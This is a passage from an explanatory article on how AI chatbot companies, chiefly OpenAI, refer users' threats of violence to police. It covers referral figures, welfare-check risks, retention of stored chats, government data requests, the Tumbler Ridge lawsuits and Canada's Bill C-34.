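News coverage of correct and mistaken referrals depends mostly on which cases become public. An arrest leaves court records and may bring a press release. If officers visit someone, find no danger and leave, there is often no public record. The person they visited has little reason to tell a reporter that a company suspected them of planning a murder. Similarly, few parents would come forward after a false accusation like the one against the father whom Google reported.

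Suppose a company makes 200 referrals, of which 40 concern people who are dangerous. If the press reports ten of those 40 and two of the 160 mistaken referrals, then ten of the 12 published cases, or 83%, will be correct, compared with 20% of all referrals.

Successful prevention is also hard to recognize. If police talk to a man who has written about attacking his workplace and he never attacks it, the visit may have stopped him, or he may never have meant it. Even an arrest doesn't prove that an attack was prevented, since some people who make detailed plans would not have carried them out.

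Missed cases usually become known only after someone gets hurt and the attacker is connected to an account. The public learned about the Tumbler Ridge account because people familiar with the matter spoke to a newspaper. News reports are less likely to cover attackers whose accounts nobody flagged or who used a chatbot under another name.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and said they were making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". According to Rijo, OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many involved threats against specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

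The two news stories can't fill that gap, partly because OpenAI chose them. The Brazilian referral probably isn't among the 200. If the farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13, he was arrested around June 20, before the third quarter began.

With more than 900 million weekly users, 200 referrals would be about one for every 4.5 million users. The count alone can't show whether OpenAI is too cautious, even though it seems very low. At the world's homicide rate of around five per 100,000 people a year, a population of 900 million would have about 11,000 killings in three months. But most killers presumably don't discuss their plans with a chatbot, and ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population. Without knowing how many people did reveal a plan, nobody can estimate the share that OpenAI found.

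In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made about 63,000 reports of child sexual abuse material per quarter, roughly 300 times its violence referrals. US law requires the abuse reports, while OpenAI decides which threats of violence to refer to the police, so the ratio doesn't measure how common abuse material is relative to planned violence.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. It says the report will discuss how well its safeguards work and include anonymized examples and "relevant data". Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of banned accounts or the number of chats that its software ends.

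A more useful report would include the number of flagged accounts, the share that reviewers dismissed, the number they referred to the police, and what the police concluded. The last figure would require many police forces to cooperate, but the request is not unrealistic, since German police already publish the share of abuse-material reports that they find irrelevant under German law.

OpenAI announced some milder measures on the same day. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person. Constantin (2026) notes in *ChatGPT teen safety* that it will also give teenagers less practical information about weapons. Ending a chat doesn't require a human to read it or anyone to call the police, so a mistake does much less harm, but ending it also doesn't warn a possible victim.

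### Suicide risk and police welfare checks

In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not report self-harm to the police because ChatGPT conversations are private. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's reviewers could still report an imminent threat to others. There is also an ethical argument for treating the two cases differently, which is that a potential murder victim has not agreed to the risk and may not know about it, while reporting a suicidal user would invade the privacy of the person at risk.

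The exclusion still seems to apply to adults, since OpenAI's April 2026 policy mentions police only for harm to others. Whether it applies to minors is less clear. In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that if a user under 18 was suicidal, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. The April policy describes notifying parents but doesn't mention contacting the authorities if the parents can't be reached.

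Suicide risk and violence risk can also overlap. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed herself, and OpenAI published its 2025 policy amid reports about a murder-suicide in Connecticut linked to ChatGPT. A reviewer who treats a conversation purely as a suicide risk may overlook a danger to the user's family, while treating it purely as a violence risk may lead the reviewer to send armed officers to someone who mainly needs a therapist.

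Those officers would usually carry out a welfare check, a visit to see whether someone is safe. Such a visit can save someone who has already taken an overdose, but it can also end with police killing the person. In June 2020 a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a welfare check. According to *The Washington Post*'s database, about a fifth of the people US police have shot dead since 2015 had a known mental illness.

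Neither fact shows how dangerous a typical check is. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many checks take place, how many deaths and injuries result, and what would have happened without a visit. They would also have to count outcomes that rarely make the news, such as handcuffs, an unwanted hospital stay or a decision never to confide in anyone again. Without such evidence, it is hard to know whether police checks triggered by chatbots would save more people than they harmed.

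Police forces in England and Wales have begun to turn down some requests for welfare checks. Under a policy called Right Care, Right Person, police generally leave health concerns to health services unless there is a crime or an immediate risk of serious harm. The government and police leaders agreed in 2023 to extend the policy nationally. Some cities elsewhere send mental health workers instead of officers. A chatbot company would have to know which service was available where the user was, and it may not know the user's address.

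For now, excluding adults' self-harm from police referral seems reasonable. Fear of forced hospitalization already leads some people to hide suicidal thoughts, and a trusted contact can check on the user without involving armed police. The exclusion is hardest to defend when a user describes an attempt in progress and has named no contact. An ambulance may then be the only help that can arrive in time, and in many places police come with it.

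### Who can read stored chats

A company that stores conversations creates a surveillance risk even if it never screens them. Employees, hackers, lawyers and police may try to read them. Screening adds flags, reviewers' notes and risk summaries to the chats, which makes sensitive conversations much easier to find.

OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. These rules are sensible, but in describing them the company does not say how many people have access, how many conversations they read or how often someone has broken the rules.

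OpenAI usually removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. In May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. The obligation to keep new data ended that September. In January 2026, a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

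This is direct evidence that people can gain access to stored chats for reasons users never considered. The publishers wanted the chats to study copyright, so this is not evidence against risk screening in particular. Removing names also protects a person less when the conversation describes their job, town and illness.

Safety laws can also make companies keep records longer, as California's three-year rule for some self-harm records will. Canada's proposed online safety law would require social media companies to preserve for one year, and then destroy, some removed content that incites violence. Such records can help investigators or a bereaved family find out what went wrong, but a user who wanted to confide in a chatbot and forget about it might prefer that no record existed.

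### Government requests to OpenAI

Unlike a referral, which the company initiates, a government request comes from an agency that already has some reason to want a user's data. OpenAI counts three types of request. Non-content requests are for details such as a name, email address or login record. Content requests are for users' messages and ChatGPT's replies. Emergency requests concern a danger of death or serious injury and are made without waiting for the usual legal process.

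The figures for late 2025 come from a half-yearly report by OpenAI, and those for early 2026 from the company's OpenAI transparency page.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts affected | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Requests rose from 309 in one half-year to 794 in the next, about 2.6 times as many. ChatGPT's weekly users grew much less, from about 800 million in October 2025 to more than 900 million, so growth in use probably explains only a small part of the increase. Investigators may have realized that chat logs can be useful evidence. Some requests may also have come from police who received a referral from OpenAI and then asked for more information.

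The totals are still tiny compared with the number of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the content of 84 accounts in response to content requests. It disclosed data for 83% of those requests but for only one of the ten emergency requests. The emergency rate may be low because OpenAI checks such requests strictly, because some were badly prepared, or because it had no matching data.

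Private chats may now reach the police more often through referrals by OpenAI than through requests for content. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 146 content requests received in the whole first half of the year. A content request normally requires a warrant or similar order, so a judge usually considers the evidence first, whereas OpenAI's own staff decide whether to make a referral.

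Critics often warn that monitoring built for emergencies will spread to other purposes. The request figures show that governments are seeking more chatbot data, and the copyright case shows that courts can order companies to keep it. But neither shows that a government has made a chatbot company search everyone's conversations for political dissent or minor crimes, so that kind of spread remains a plausible prediction.

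### The dispute over a duty to report

Canada's privacy law allows companies to disclose personal information to the authorities when they believe there is a risk of significant harm, but does not require them to. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, ministers argued that companies should have less freedom to decide. AI minister Evan Solomon summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa and wrote afterward that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". Justice minister Sean Fraser said the government would make changes if OpenAI did not do so quickly. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police.

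Teachers, students and a principal who survived the shooting made a similar argument in complaints filed in California in September 2026. They allege that OpenAI knew the attacker was planning the shooting and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI has confirmed only that it banned the account for misuse connected with violence. No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true.

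The 30 new lawsuits brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation and said the province intended to join the litigation if this would not interfere with the families' access to justice (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). If the plaintiffs win, companies could in effect acquire a duty to warn without a new statute, much as therapists in California did in 1976.

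Even the threat of such lawsuits could lead a company that thinks only about its legal costs to report too many people. The families of people killed in an attack can sue for very large sums, while someone who gets an unnecessary police visit may never learn which company caused it.

Geist argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that companies should first have to publish their standards for escalating a case and how many disclosures they make to governments and police each year. If the published standards turn out to be too strict, he would have the government develop uniform ones. He opposes lowering the reporting threshold because users could face police investigations "or worse", and because the same rule would presumably extend to email, text messages and stored documents. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them, and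 that he sees no significant difference with a chatbot.

The comparison with email providers is weaker because a chatbot answers the user and may give someone practical help with an attack. Its company therefore has a stronger responsibility to notice danger than an email provider has. That responsibility doesn't mean every alarming conversation should go to the police, since the company can also refuse to help.

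Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that the police could make good use of more reports. He told BetaKit that they lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people tell chatbots, including messages from people with mental health problems. He also warned that policies made in response to a horrific crime may fail to prevent the next one. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far private companies should be "compelled to work on behalf of the state".

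OpenAI defends keeping some discretion. It told BetaKit that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families and may raise privacy concerns. In October it said it has a role alongside police, families and mental health professionals, who have authority and context it lacks.

Vincent Paquin, a psychiatry professor at McGill University, supports outside oversight and has suggested a California law on catastrophic AI risks as a model. But that law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed or wounded 33 people, so a Canadian law with the same definition would not have covered the shooting.

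### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). It covers chatbots as well as social media and would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. It does not impose the firm duty to report that some people demanded after the shooting. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

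The first-reading text published by the Parliament of Canada would require the commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The text doesn't mention imminence. In Canadian criminal law, reasonable suspicion requires only a reasonable possibility, which is less than the probability required for reasonable belief. The guidelines could therefore recommend many more referrals than OpenAI makes now, although the commission could add stricter conditions and would have to consider privacy and free expression.

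The guidelines are also separate from the duties that chatbot operators must meet, so a company that ignored them would not obviously break the law. A court hearing a lawsuit might still use them to judge what a careful company would have done. They cover only danger to other people, so companies would not be expected under them to report suicidal users to the police.

The bill requires a chatbot to immediately interrupt the interaction and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or seriously hurt someone. This would guarantee that users see a way to reach a person. If the chatbot may not continue the conversation afterward, the requirement might also force the kind of abrupt break that some researchers consider a missed opportunity.

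The bill states that it does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. But as in California, it would in effect require constant screening, because a chatbot has to check every conversation to interrupt every user who mentions suicide. By contrast, the bill's duties for social media companies do not apply to private messages between people.

The bill would give Geist part of what he asked for. Chatbot operators would have to publish their criteria for notifying the police, if they had any, and the number of notifications. They would also have to tell the commission the circumstances of each case, but the public version would omit them. Accredited researchers could request other data from companies, but not the circumstances of police notifications. Like OpenAI's figure of 200 referrals, the published counts would not show how many of the people referred were dangerous,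 and the bill does not specifically require companies to report this.

Opponents of the bill expect it to increase surveillance. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions*, an opinion article that a civil liberties group republished, predicts that unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor more chats and disclose more of them to the police. More monitoring seems likelier than more disclosure, because the bill requires crisis interruption but leaves police notification to guidelines. The government's own review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the constitutional rights the bill may affect.

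Much of the political debate has been about other parts of the bill, especially a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) says his committee testimony focused on the ban, the many issues left to regulation, and online hate. Schuler reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that OpenMedia, a digital rights group, asked the same committee to make the new commission more independent and to build protection for rights into companies' safety plans.

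As of December 5, 2026, the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee. In February, Marc Miller, the minister responsible, declined to tie the planned legislation to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. He later cited the shooting when he defended the bill before the committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Even if Parliament passes the bill soon, the police guidelines will take time. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition member who said the government's own estimates show that appointing the commission and producing rules or guidance would probably take 12 to 18 months or more. Until then, Canadian law leaves companies largely free to decide whether to call the police about a user's threats.
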